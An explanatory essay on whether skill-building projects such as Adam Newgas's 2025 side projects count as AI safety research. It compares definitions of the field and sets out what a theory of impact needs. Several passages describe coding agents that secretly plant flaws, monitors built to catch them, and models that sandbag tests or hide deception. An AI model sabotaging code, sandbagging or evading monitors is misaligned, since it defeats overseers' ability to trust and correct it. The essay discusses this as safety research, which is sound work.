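# Skill-Building Projects and the Boundary of AI Safety Research

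## The 2025 dispute over three small projects

AI safety research aims to reduce the harm artificial intelligence could do through misuse, accidents, or the pursuit of goals its makers never intended. People who want to enter the field often begin with small technical projects that take a few days or weeks and mostly teach them machine learning, which is building programs that learn from data. These are skill-building projects, meaning that their main expected benefit is what the author learns rather than what the author finds or produces. People disagree about whether such projects count as safety research, and a short exchange in 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many people in the field publish informally, made the disagreement public.

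The dispute began when Adam Newgas, who blogs as Boris the Brave, posted an account of his side projects, *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)* (Newgas, 2025). The post links to one of his write-ups from 11 September, so it was published no earlier than that day. He had spent the summer in MATS, the Machine Learning Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. According to MATS's *Summer 2025* page, the cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors and ran for ten weeks from June through August.

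Newgas's main project that summer was with Redwood Research, which works on AI control, the study of safeguards that hold even if a model is working against the people who run it. MATS (2025) lists the project as "Creating a Realistic SWE Sabotage Setting for Control Research", with Buck Shlegeris as mentor. The aim was to find out whether a malicious coding agent, an AI system that writes software with little supervision, could subtly corrupt the code it produces. Of his projects, this one most clearly fit the heading "AI Safety Research Projects" in his post, but he left it out because he was not ready to write about it and Redwood sets a high bar for publication.

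### The projects

The personality quiz began as a plan to give language models the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people into sixteen types. Newgas could not get the scoring key for free and turned to an online quiz that assigns people to one of the four school houses in the Harry Potter novels. He put each question to each model 20 times and simulated how often each house would score highest. *Claude is a Ravenclaw* (BorisTheBrave, 2025) reported the results for 17 models in July. Ravenclaw, the house of the studious, was the most likely result for 14 of them.

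Newgas named the next project Uppishcase. He had noticed that people who write system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, capitalize phrases like "MUST NOT" for emphasis. He wanted to let an operator smoothly adjust the emphasis on a single instruction. He looked for a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to capital letters and pushed chosen words along it. Early results were promising, but in a more advanced model any push weakened the text, and a second attempt with a different method did about as badly.

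For the last project, he made Conway's Game of Life run fast on a graphics processor. The game is a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. He wrote versions in CUDA and Triton, two tools for programming such chips. *Accelerated Game Of Life with CUDA / Triton* (BorisTheBrave, 2025) reports an overall speed-up of 120 times.

### The objection, and what Newgas had already conceded

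One reader commented that the projects were cool and likeable but "hard to label" as safety research. The commenter thought their main value was practice in general machine-learning skills, which a person could apply to a broad variety of problems, but added that they might have missed a more direct link to a theory of impact or a threat model. A search of the thread turned up no reply from Newgas or anyone else.

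Newgas had conceded much of this before anyone raised it. He described the Game of Life work as "more a project to develop my Research Engineer skills than any useful research". (A research engineer builds and runs a research team's code, experiments and infrastructure.) He reported that the quiz gave him practice with Inspect, a software framework for testing models, and gave his readers some amusement. He also distinguished all three projects from what he called "Actual Research", and described short projects as a welcome break from it.

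He claimed more for the idea behind the quiz than for the quiz itself. He argued that tests designed for people come with human results for comparison, and that if they predict anything about people, they might also trace out a range of personalities that a model moves among internally. He also still thought Uppishcase was a plausible research direction, though finding the right method would take more searching. The commenter's description therefore fits the three projects unevenly. It matches the Game of Life almost word for word, but it fits Uppishcase worst, because Newgas started that project to get a working tool and the learning was what remained when the tool did not work.

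In June, BorisTheBrave (2025) had written up an earlier batch of projects in *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, from a sabbatical he was spending on "upskilling in AI Safety". In one, he tried to find out how language models multiply numbers. In another, he trained a toy model to memorise random true-or-false facts and found that it could store about two bits per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). He later learned that this was a standard result. In the last, he tried a new and more efficient kind of sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. He found a small improvement to it and then dropped it.

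A reader commenting on *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* objected at some length to the word "failed", because each project had code and a write-up, which is further than most failed projects get. The reader did not object to "AI safety research", despite having read the projects closely enough to comment on the appendix of one write-up. Yet when asked about collaborators, Newgas said he had started all of the projects "just intending to learn", so by his own account they were as much skill-building as the Game of Life project was. All three June projects belong to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which is one of MATS's research tracks. The most likely explanation for the reader's silence is that this was a familiar safety subject and people mainly ask about purpose when the subject looks unfamiliar, although one reader's silence is weak evidence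 of how a community uses a term.

### What a link to safety would look like

The commenter used two terms that are routine in MATS, the programme Newgas was attending. A threat model describes how AI would cause a particular harm, including which system is involved, what failure or misuse occurs, and under what conditions. A theory of impact, also called a theory of change, states the causal chain from a piece of work to a reduction in such harm. The MATS organisers asked every scholar for both in *Research Plan* (2024), the instructions for the summer cohort a year before Newgas's. They gave 20 of the 100 available points to the threat model and 40 to the theory of change, including whether the proposed mechanism seemed reasonable and whether the scholar had named the assumptions it depends on. The commenter was holding a few spare-time projects to roughly the standard that MATS had set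 for a scholar's main project.

In Newgas's control project, the threat model is a company that lets a coding agent write its software while the agent secretly plants flaws in it. One possible theory of impact is that a realistic test setting would let researchers measure how often an agent gets away with this and which monitoring methods catch it. Developers would then adopt the better methods, and fewer planted flaws would reach software that people depend on. Any of these steps could fail. Developers might ignore the results, or the test setting might resemble real software too little to be informative. But because the steps are spelled out, a critic can argue about a specific one.

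The same exercise gives different results for the side projects. The Game of Life contains no AI system, so nothing in it could fail or be misused in the relevant way. For Uppishcase, a sympathetic reader could argue that operators write their prohibitions into system prompts, that a model may do the prohibited thing if it gives a prohibition too little weight, and that finer control over weight would make this rarer. Newgas himself offered a more practical motive, that adding or deleting a line in a prompt can change a model's behaviour abruptly, and he named no harm that would follow.

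A reader of *Claude is a Ravenclaw* on LessWrong joked that a sufficiently capable Slytherin (the house of the cunning and ambitious) would not answer as a Slytherin, and called the results the clearest case yet of sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately hides its abilities on a test. The joke gave the quiz a threat model of sorts, and the worry behind it is a real one for any questionnaire given to models. Newgas also came close to a safety question when he later ran the quiz on a few more models, including a small open model with extra training on bad medical advice. That model's chance of Slytherin was 1.7 per cent, against zero for the ordinary version, while Ravenclaw rose from 51.1 to 90.1 per cent. He published the figures without drawing any conclusions from them. In any case, it is doubtful that a quiz like this measures anything stable in a model, which the chain requires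 as its first step.

So the commenter was largely right about direct value, the benefit that comes when someone uses a project's findings or tools to reduce harm from AI. None of the three projects showed much of it. Indirect value is benefit that comes through the person or the field, such as skills, evidence of ability, and contacts. A project can have indirect value even when it has little direct value. When Newgas rediscovered the two-bits-per-parameter result, the finding was worth little to anyone else because others already had it, but he learned how to set up and analyse an experiment of that kind.

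The field already recognises indirect value. MATS, for example, says it helps expand the supply of talent for safety research, partly by equipping scholars to work at existing organisations. A weekend project can likewise have a theory of impact that runs through its participants. The commenter's request for a "more direct link" suggests that they saw the indirect one but thought it too weak to justify the label.

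The connection to safety is loose because the skills are so broad. Someone who can make code run faster on a graphics processor can use that ability to run safety experiments, build more powerful models more cheaply, or render films. Building more powerful models adds to capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do as distinct from how safely they do it. The commenter did not accuse Newgas of advancing capabilities, and nothing in the exchange suggests that he did. But when the benefit of a project lies in general skill, its value for safety depends on where its author works afterwards, which can't be learned from the project itself. Newgas was already doing control research with Redwood, which was good evidence that he would use his skills for safety.

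### Three questions in one

Newgas's title and the comment on it both conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether a project is safety research, whether it is worth doing, and whether anyone should fund it, or credit its author for it, as safety work.

Whether a project counts as safety research depends on the criterion. Judged by subject, the quiz could qualify because it is about how language models behave, but the Game of Life could not. Judged by what the author hoped to find or build, Uppishcase has the strongest claim. If the criterion is the expected effect on safety by any route, including through the author's later career, all three projects might qualify. But so would a linear algebra course or a good night's sleep before an experiment, and readers could no longer tell from the label what the work is about. That is a strong reason to keep indirect value out of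 the definition of safety research, however much it matters for other purposes.

Whether the projects were worth doing is a separate question, and the commenter never denied that they were. It depends on what would have happened without them, including what Newgas would have done with the time. He did them in his spare time during an intense programme and found them restful. A modest gain in skill is enough to justify them if he would otherwise have taken the evening off, but they look worse if he would otherwise have made more progress on the control setting. He learned from the Game of Life project that his experience with C and assembly, two languages close to the hardware, carried over well to CUDA. That is useful for an aspiring research engineer to know, though it would hardly merit a paper.

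Funding and credit involve people other than the researcher. Newgas asked for no money in the post, so only recognition was at stake, and this field has few gatekeepers for that. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community outside academia in which young researchers train, find funding and publish their own work. Researchers there choose how to label their work, and readers may or may not object in the comments. Readers' enthusiasm is a poor substitute for an editor's judgement. Newgas, for example, noted with some annoyance that the Harry Potter quiz was his top post on LessWrong.

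A funder can decide what to pay for without settling whether a project counts as safety research. It can fund a project as training from its safety budget if it expects the trainee to do useful safety work later. It can also turn down a project that is safety research by any definition because the project is badly designed or someone else has already done it. The label matters most to people who have only the label to go on, such as a newcomer looking for an example of safety research to imitate, or a donor who wants to know how much safety research a grant has paid for.

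## Definitions of AI safety research and what they include

People who disagree about whether a project is AI safety research are often drawing the field's boundary in different ways. Four are common:

- By aim, a project counts if the people doing it are trying to reduce harm from AI.
- By expected effect, it counts if it should make such harm less likely or less severe, going by what people could know when it began.
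- By subject matter, it counts if it deals with one of the field's recognised topics, such as interpretability or AI control.
- By community, it counts if people who belong to the field do it, or accept it as the kind of thing they do.

Newgas's control project with Redwood Research passes all four tests, so its classification doesn't depend on which one we choose. His side projects pass some tests and fail others.

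### The Safety Conception

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a definition they call the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to the field if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". The definition covers harms of every kind and size, so a project to stop lending software from discriminating belongs to the field just as much as a project to stop an AI system from helping terrorists.

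Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition is broad, but it excludes both much of the work on power and legitimacy in the use of AI and work on how AI might enable new kinds of political representation, because neither is mainly about preventing harm. They also allow one project to belong to several fields.

They think many safety researchers would agree with this definition if asked but often don't apply it. To describe this gap, they use a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. People's manifest concept is the one they believe they are using, while their operative concept is the one that determines which cases they accept in practice. For example, a chess club might describe itself as open to anyone who loves the game but turn away everyone below a certain rating.

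One sign of such a gap is that people often treat AI safety as mainly or only about catastrophes that future systems might cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point to the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work. According to its introduction, the site exists foremost because misaligned powerful AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. Researchers who think of the field this way tend to treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal, although that work is plainly meant to reduce harm from AI.

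The other sign is the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. Safety engineers identify the ways a system could cause harm, estimate how likely each one is, and recommend how to reduce the total risk. On this view, a project counts as AI safety only if it uses these methods. That would exclude philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power, as well as proposals to license large models, even though the people behind both want to prevent harm.

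Harding and Kirk-Giannini care about what counts as AI safety research because the label has practical consequences. A field's boundaries influence what researchers read, whom they work with and which standards they apply to each other's work. They also help determine whom outsiders treat as experts and whose advice policymakers hear. The label affects funding too, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask safety funders to be open to projects whose authors don't mention catastrophe. In their example of how gatekeeping can happen, two teams run similar experiments on present-day models, and only one adds that the lessons should carry over to future systems. If the field is about future catastrophe, only that team has done safety research, and the teams most likely to add the claim are those that already accept this view of the field.

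Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge a concept of AI safety by two purposes: it should explain what the field's central projects have in common, and using it should help reduce harm. On the first purpose, they argue that narrower definitions hide real connections. A language model, for example, produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. They argue that wider definitions also fail, because it is hard to see what unites a field that includes projects with other aims. This is another reason to keep skill-building out of the definition, since the things that made Newgas a better engineer have little else in common.

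Their argument about the second purpose is weaker. They imagine three research communities, each organised around one conception, and conclude that the one using the Safety Conception would prevent the most harm because it ranks projects by how much harm they are expected to prevent. But a community that ranks projects well by that standard will prevent the most harm almost by definition. Ranking projects by their expected effect is also different from admitting them by what their authors intend, since two projects with the same aim can have very different prospects. The argument supports using expected effect to set priorities, but it doesn't settle which test should decide what counts as AI safety research.

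### Competing definitions

Some people want a much narrower field. Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, argued in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that stopping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly are different problems and need different names. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply to this kind of worry that a broad field need not neglect extinction, since work on it will rank first if it has the most merit, though they suspect it won't. Part of the disagreement over the term is therefore about how large the risks are, and a definition can't settle that.

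In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) use a review of published research to argue for a broad view of AI safety. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and then followed citations from 11 influential papers. From the resulting 2,783 candidates, they removed papers that were not mainly about AI, whose stated motivation showed no clear concern with making AI safe, or that applied only to one narrow domain. Of the 383 that remained, the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, which can make a model's outputs unreliable. According to Tech Policy Press' summary of the review, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested ways of reducing a risk.

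The review is good evidence that many researchers outside the LessWrong community publish work they regard as making AI safe. It is weaker evidence about how much of the field is concerned with extinction. A search for "robust" is bound to find a lot of work on noisy data, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of extinction happens. They also stopped collecting papers in November 2023. These limits don't undermine their modest conclusion that the field should have room for people who work on AI safety without sharing the concern about extinction.

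Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines safety as "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". This is a condition that people want when they use AI, so to define a research field from it, one has to add something like "work that helps bring this condition about or shows that it holds". The resulting test is demanding because, for Habli, risk depends on a particular use in a particular setting, and the people it affects should have a say in whether it is acceptable. For the quiz to meet it, one would have to name a use of AI that the results make less risky, and there isn't an obvious one. Uppishcase does better because companies use system prompts.

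In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from safety science, which is concerned with harm to human health, property and the environment. They argue that in discussions of AI, "safety" has come to cover new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, as well as milder harms, such as damage to people's mood or emotional wellbeing. They don't judge whether this change is good or bad overall. They say a broader concept pushes developers to specify which harms they have dealt with, but the word stops being useful if everything is a safety issue. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and seven others (2025) describe growing pressure from governments and researchers to look beyond physical harm.

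Fearnley and Habli thus treat extinction as a recent addition to the meaning of "safety". A participant in the LessWrong discussion *A note on terminology* says instead that the people who first used "AI safety" in that community always meant existential safety, the prevention of threats to humanity's survival. According to this participant, they chose the plainer phrase to gain mainstream acceptance. This partly worked, but outsiders began using the phrase for other things, so the community needed a new word, "alignment". *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* agrees that people coined "alignment" for the hard technical problem within existential safety: how to build a system that shares your goals closely enough that you can delegate to it and trust it not to turn against you.

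The two histories are compatible because they follow different groups of people who came to use the same term. But they make it hard to settle the boundary by appealing to what "AI safety" originally meant. They are also of limited use here because, like most of this literature, they address which harms belong to the field. The dispute over Newgas's side projects is about how closely a project has to be connected to any harm, so adding more harms to the list would not help decide whether work on the Game of Life counts.

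### The three projects under the four tests

The table applies each test to the three side projects. It treats direct value and indirect value separately where the difference changes the answer.

| Project | Aim | Expected effect | Subject matter | Community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality quiz | No. Newgas wanted fun and practice, though he had hopes for the wider method | Close to zero from the results, slightly positive through his skills | Borderline. It measures how models behave, but no harmful behaviour | Yes by author and venue, unclear by acceptance |
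| Uppishcase (instruction weighting) | Doubtful. He wanted better control over models but named no harm | Small but positive at the start, when the method might have worked | Yes. Researchers already study how to steer models in this way | Yes by author and venue, unclear by acceptance |
| Game of Life on a GPU | Only if a remote aim counts | None from the code, slightly positive through his skills if he uses them for safety | No. It involves no AI system | Yes by author, doubtful by acceptance |

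Uppishcase fits the subject matter of AI safety research well because it combines two techniques that Harding and Kirk-Giannini list as ways to reduce harm from models already in use: writing system prompts and altering a model's internal activity while it runs. The quiz is harder to classify because Harding and Kirk-Giannini include the study of how current systems behave, on the grounds that people need to understand a system before they can prevent it from causing harm, but they describe safety evaluation more narrowly. It means finding out whether a model can produce harmful outputs, and a preference for Ravenclaw is not harmful.

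The entries in the community column depend on which version of the test one uses. All three projects pass if the work only has to be done by a member of the community. Newgas was a MATS fellow, and he wrote in *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)* that he got many of his ideas from being surrounded by people preoccupied with AI safety. If other members have to accept the work as safety research, the only evidence is one commenter who doubted the label.

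### Remote aims

The hardest cell to fill in the table is the one for the Game of Life under "Aim". Newgas did the project to become a better research engineer, presumably partly so that he could work on safety. If a project's aims include every further goal it is meant to serve, he did aim this one at reducing harm from AI. The Safety Conception sets no limit on how remote an aim may be.

A linear algebra course would count as AI safety research by the same reasoning. One reason to exclude the course is that it is not research, since the student is learning what mathematicians already know. This is also a reason to exclude the Game of Life project, which Newgas did not regard as useful research in its own right. But requiring a project to be research does not exclude every such case. Suppose a physicist writes an original thesis on turbulence because a doctorate will help her get a job at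 an AI safety organisation. Her thesis is research, and she wrote it in order to reduce harm from AI eventually, but it is still about turbulence, and classifying it as AI safety research would be a mistake.

Limiting the number of steps between a project and the harm it prevents would not solve this. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count philosophical work on whether AI systems are agents, which is many steps from preventing any harm. But any benefit from that work would come from its arguments, whereas the turbulence thesis helps only through what the physicist learns by writing it. A sensible reading of "aimed at" therefore requires researchers to intend their findings or tools to help reduce harm, however many steps that takes. On this reading, neither the linear algebra course nor the Game of Life is safety research, even if both are useful to a future safety researcher.

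One way to tell the two kinds of aim apart is to ask whether the author would still have reason to do the work if they were given the finished result beforehand. Newgas would have been satisfied with a working version of Uppishcase, but a fast Game of Life would have left him with as much reason to write his own, because he wanted to know how to do it. The quiz falls somewhere between, because he wanted to know which house Claude belonged in but would have missed the practice with Inspect and some of the fun.

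This check shows whether someone is after a result, but not whether they want it in order to reduce harm. Uppishcase remains doubtful on the second point, because finer control over a system prompt would be useful to someone running a shopping assistant as well as to someone trying to prevent a disaster.

Motives are often mixed. A student might repeat a published safety experiment mainly for practice while also intending to tell people if the original result doesn't replicate. Since Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow a project to serve several purposes, the second aim should be enough to make the project safety research as well as skill-building.

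Defining safety research by its aim has a further difficulty, which resembles the gatekeeping that Harding and Kirk-Giannini complain about. Two engineers could run the same Uppishcase experiment, one to stop models from ignoring prohibitions and the other to make a chatbot's tone easier to adjust. Only the first would be doing safety research under this definition, but the second could qualify by adding a sentence to the introduction. However, people's aims also affect what they measure and when they consider a project finished. The first engineer would have to find out whether her method still works when a user tries to get around it, while the second could stop once the tone is right. Readers can therefore judge a project's aim partly from the work itself.

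### Effects, subjects and communities

Defining safety research by its effects avoids the problem of motives, but the definition can't depend on actual effects. If it did, Uppishcase would have stopped being safety research when the experiment failed, and the field's official record would contain only successes. Students and mentors also need to classify projects before anyone knows how they turn out. For instance, the effect of the control setting Newgas built depends on what other people do with it later.

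The test therefore has to use expected effect, which means weighing each possible outcome by its probability and subtracting what would have happened anyway. The answer depends on whether the assumed causal chain is right, and it varies with people's beliefs about AI. Someone who thinks that models will never work against their users would expect almost no benefit from control research, and would have to conclude that it isn't safety research. It seems more natural for this person to say that it is safety research based on a mistake. And if benefits through the author's career count, the linear algebra course would again qualify as safety research.

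Even so, expected effect comes closest to what people want from the field. They fund safety research to reduce harm, not because they like its topics or admire the intentions behind it. A defender of the test can also point out that Harding and Kirk-Giannini use expected contribution to describe how a well-run field would set its priorities. But the test can work well for setting priorities without also determining what counts as safety research, because a project can belong to the field and still be its lowest priority.

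Most newcomers first encounter the field by topic. D'Alessandro and Kirk‐Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, define AI safety by the goal of reducing harm, then survey approaches to it, including scalable oversight (how to supervise systems more capable than their designers) and corrigibility (how to ensure powerful systems don't resist being shut down or changed). A list like this makes classification easy, but a pointless interpretability experiment would qualify as safety research, while an important project on a new topic wouldn't until someone updated the list. For example, a list that predated research on AI control would have excluded Newgas's main project at MATS.

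The complaint about pointless work is less serious than it sounds, because a definition of a field need not also be a standard of quality. A bad history book is still a history book. A subject test is also practical, since one can apply it without knowing what anybody intended. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covered every alignment paper on a large preprint server and every post on the Alignment Forum. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry in the survey, so they could hardly have investigated every author's motives. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did consider motives, but only those stated in the papers they reviewed, and only after a keyword search had reduced the papers to a manageable number.

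The survey also used a community test. It included every post on the Alignment Forum, so what counted depended partly on where people had published it. There is a case for this test. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use "field" to mean a cohesive community of researchers who study a subject. The participant in *A note on terminology* calls "alignment" a rebrand of a community that used to call its work "safety". If the name changes while the people and their problems stay the same, the people may be a better guide to the field than the name.

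Defining AI safety research by membership in a research community would count a member's idle experiment but exclude an outsider's excellent one. A better test is whether people who work on a problem would use or build on the project's findings, since they are often well placed to judge. But the answer depends on whom one asks. A specialist in noisy data and a regular on the Alignment Forum might each reject much of what the other calls AI safety. Whichever group draws the boundary also influences which experts governments consult.

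Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* treats safety as a "boundary object", a term from sociology for something that several communities share and use in their own ways without agreeing on a definition. Its example is the White House's Executive Order 14110, in which safety ranged from civil rights to biosecurity. Officials, engineers and campaigners could all work with the order while meaning different things by "safety". This flexibility is less helpful to a newcomer deciding whether to list a GPU project under "AI safety research" on an application, because the answer depends on which of these communities will read it.

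## What a credible theory of impact must contain

People can ask how a project would reduce harm from AI and check the answer step by step, whatever they call the project. A complete theory of impact covers the harm and how it arises, the question the project answers, who would use the answer, which decision or system they would change, how much the risk would fall, and what would happen without the project. A project can do well on most of these points and still achieve nothing because it fails on one that its author never considered.

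In a hypothetical project, a student spends two months building a monitor, a small, cheap model that reads the code an AI agent has written and flags anything suspicious. She wants to know whether it can catch flaws the agent planted on purpose. Her project is similar to the control work Newgas did at MATS, but more modest.

### The chain, link by link

The student can take her threat model from Newgas's control project, adding only that the company's engineers are too busy to read every line the agent writes. She could support this threat model with a real incident, an experiment in which a model planted flaws under realistic conditions, or an argument that common training methods encourage such behaviour. Threat models often fail because they are vague. Someone who writes only that "models might deceive us" hasn't specified which model, what it would lie about or what damage would follow,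 so no experiment could count for or against the claim.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses a formula from risk analysis that can expose a vague theory of impact: risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability. The multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. A driver can reduce the risk from car crashes by driving more slowly (less hazard), choosing safer roads (less exposure) or wearing a seat belt (less vulnerability). An author who can't say which of these factors a project would lower probably doesn't have a threat model yet.

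The project also needs a question that has more than one possible answer and whose answer would change what people do. "How do coding agents work?" is too loose. A much better question is "Does a cheap monitor catch nine in ten planted flaws without flagging so much honest code that engineers switch it off?" Good evidence would include a comparison with simpler methods and a test on flaws the student hadn't seen while building the monitor. *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, a guide for newcomers by a researcher at the research organisation Timaeus, similarly advises that each day's experiment should matter to the project, and the project to the wider research agenda. The usual mistake is to answer an easier question and treat it as the original one.

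A credible theory of impact should name a team that would use the result, which is much harder than writing that "the community" will. The best evidence that a team would use it is that the team has asked for something similar or can tell the researcher what result would change its plans. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) gives several examples of tools that lacked users. Researchers built a series of programs to label what each neuron in an image model responds to, and in Segerie's view none of them changed how people make such models safer. He also ran two hackathons on misleading patterns in training data and urged participants to try interpretability tools, but nobody did, which he admits is weak evidence.

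Even an interested user may not change anything, because safeguards cost money and can make a product worse. For example, adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to fool it, worked well enough to become a standard baseline in research. But it made image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures and considerably more expensive to train. Hendrycks and Mazeika reported in 2022 that most deployed image classifiers were trained without it for these reasons. The student should therefore find out how much her monitor would cost to run and how often it would interrupt an engineer unnecessarily.

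A good test result can be most misleading at the next link, how much the risk would fall. Redwood Research once trained a classifier to recognise text that described injuries, and tried to make it extremely reliable. According to Segerie, the share of such passages it missed fell from 2.5 per cent to 0.003 per cent on text like its training data, a roughly 800-fold improvement. But when people tried to fool it using a software tool, the time they took to find a passage that got through rose only from 13 minutes to 26. The first result would be the relevant one for a threat model about accidents, but the student's threat model is about an agent that is trying to get flaws past her, so she should care much more about the second kind of test.

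Finally, she has to ask what would have happened without her. Someone else might have built the monitor a few months later, or the company might have built it itself. The evidence includes how many people already work on the problem and whether anyone has a commercial reason to solve it. Segerie reports that in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, an AI safety training programme, were about interpretability. One more interpretability project probably added less than the same effort would have on a neglected subject. The most common mistake is to assume that nobody else would have done anything about the problem.

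### Multiplying the links

We can use invented numbers to show how the links in the student's chain combine. She has a 30% chance of a sound result. If the result is sound, there is a 5% chance that a developer adopts the monitor. If a developer adopts it, there is a 20% chance that nobody else would have found an equivalent soon.

0.30 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.003, or 0.3%

The project therefore has about a 1 in 333 chance of making a difference by this route. If each project takes two months, students would do about 55 years of work, on average, for each one that made a difference.

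Whether the project justifies two months of a student's time depends on how much an adopted monitor would reduce harm, which the 0.3% doesn't measure. If adopting the monitor would lower a developer's chance of a serious sabotage incident from 2% to 1.5% a year, the project's expected reduction is 0.3% of half a percentage point, or 1.5 in 100,000 a year. That would be trivial if the incident meant a one-day outage, but it would easily justify the project if the incident were likely to kill tens of thousands of people.

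The calculation is most useful for deciding where to put effort. Doubling any of the three figures doubles the product, but some are easier to double. The student may have no way to raise her chance of a sound result from 30% to 60%, yet she might well raise the chance of adoption from 5% to 10% by asking a developer's security team, before she starts, how many false alarms they would tolerate.

Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose the 5% came from a survey in which developers had adopted 5% of all proposed monitors, sound or not. If developers never adopt unsound monitors, every adopted monitor comes from the 30% that are sound, so a sound monitor has about a 17% chance of adoption. The product then rises from 0.3% to 1%. Dependence between the steps can also lower the product. Developers are keenest to adopt tools they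 were already looking for, and those are the tools somebody else is most likely to build. If the chance that nobody else would have supplied an adopted monitor is 5%, not 20%, the product falls to 0.075%.

The result also looks more precise than it is. If each of the three guesses could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the true product could be anywhere from about 0.04% to 2.4%. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but an enthusiastic author is likely to be too optimistic at every step. The result also depends on how many steps the plan is divided into. If the student divides adoption into five stages and gives each a 55% chance, she gets 5% overall, whereas 80% at each stage gives 33%. Few people can tell a 55% step from an 80% step here, so a critic can make almost any plan look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps.

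The product omits some considerations. The same monitor might also help by another route, such as giving a regulator a standard to require, and the chances of separate routes add up. If somebody else would have built it a year later, the student has still provided a year of protection, which the 20% doesn't include. A bad result can also do harm. If developers adopt even one unsound monitor in a hundred, the student has a 0.7% chance (70% × 1%) of giving a company false confidence in its code. That is more than twice her chance of making a useful difference, so the calculation should include it. The arithmetic is therefore better for comparing two projects under the same assumptions than for deciding whether one project passes a fixed threshold.

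### Existential-risk sheets

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika tried to make this kind of reasoning routine by proposing that researchers attach an "x-risk sheet" to their safety papers. The sheet is a 15-item questionnaire about how the work affects existential risk, which Hendrycks and Mazeika define as risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential.

The first eight items cover long-term impact. Authors explain how the work should reduce existential risk, which hazards or failures it affects directly, and which contributing factors it affects indirectly. They describe a future scenario in which the research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life or, failing that, do a great deal of good. Then they tick a box for each weakness that applies, such as findings that rest on strong theoretical assumptions, methods that depend on human reliability, or safety gains that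 greatly reduce usefulness. The next six items cover the balance between safety and capabilities, including one where authors argue against their own work by describing how it might bring danger sooner. A final item is for anything else they want to add.

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the sheet for five papers, including one they had co-written that introduced 25 text adventure games. Every action in the games has a moral label, so researchers can measure how often an AI player behaves badly. Hendrycks and Mazeika conceded that the games offered few chances to seize power, the behaviour that worries many people most, but argued that a system has to learn basic human values first. They also disclosed that they had sped up a popular software library to finish their experiments. They thought this mattered little because other tools already gave a similar speed-up, which is the same counterfactual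 reasoning the student needs.

The sheets are helpful because they force authors to write down claims that others can check. But authors grade themselves, and Hendrycks and Mazeika chose all five examples as papers that reduce risk, so we can't tell whether a weak project's sheet would have looked any different. The questions also leave gaps in the middle of the chain. They don't cover who in particular would use the result or whether anyone else was about to produce it, so a student could answer all 15 thoughtfully without speaking to a developer.

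Hendrycks and Mazeika would themselves object to treating the chain as a strict requirement. They call it "simplistic" to demand that all work reduce risk directly, because accidents in complex systems rarely have one root cause. An operator who has seen too many false alarms may ignore a real one, managers under pressure may cut corners, and an organisation's attitude to safety affects everything its staff do. Research that makes a safeguard cheaper may prevent an accident that nobody could have described beforehand.

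This is a good argument against insisting on a direct effect, but it doesn't remove the need to describe an indirect one. "This method halves the cost of monitoring, so more companies will monitor their agents" is a good theory of impact, and a critic can ask whether cost was stopping them. The same goes for a project that works through its author's later career. Multiplication is less helpful in such cases because several causes may reinforce each other, so the author may only be able to name the factor the project would affect and say how anyone could tell that it had changed.

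### Twenty reasons to look inside a model

Interpretability researchers have argued about their theories of impact more fully than researchers in any other part of the field. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Nanda (2022) listed 20 arguments he had heard for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms a model has learned by examining its internal parts. Some concern the models themselves, such as checking a finished system for hidden deception before release. Others depend on how people respond to the research. Better tools might give regulators something to require, or make it embarrassingly clear how little anyone understands. A small discussion group rated helping other alignment research highest and cooperation between rival developers lowest, though Nanda warned readers not to take these quick ratings seriously.

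Most entries on the list are only a sentence or two long, and working through their reasoning reveals problems. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, did this for audits in a comment on *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. He argued that if an audit finds a model safe, the developer could have released it safely without the audit. If the audit finds the model dangerous, the developer holds it back and someone less careful releases another one. An audit therefore helps only if people were unsure about the danger, the tools produce evidence that convinces most of them, and the time this gains makes a difference.

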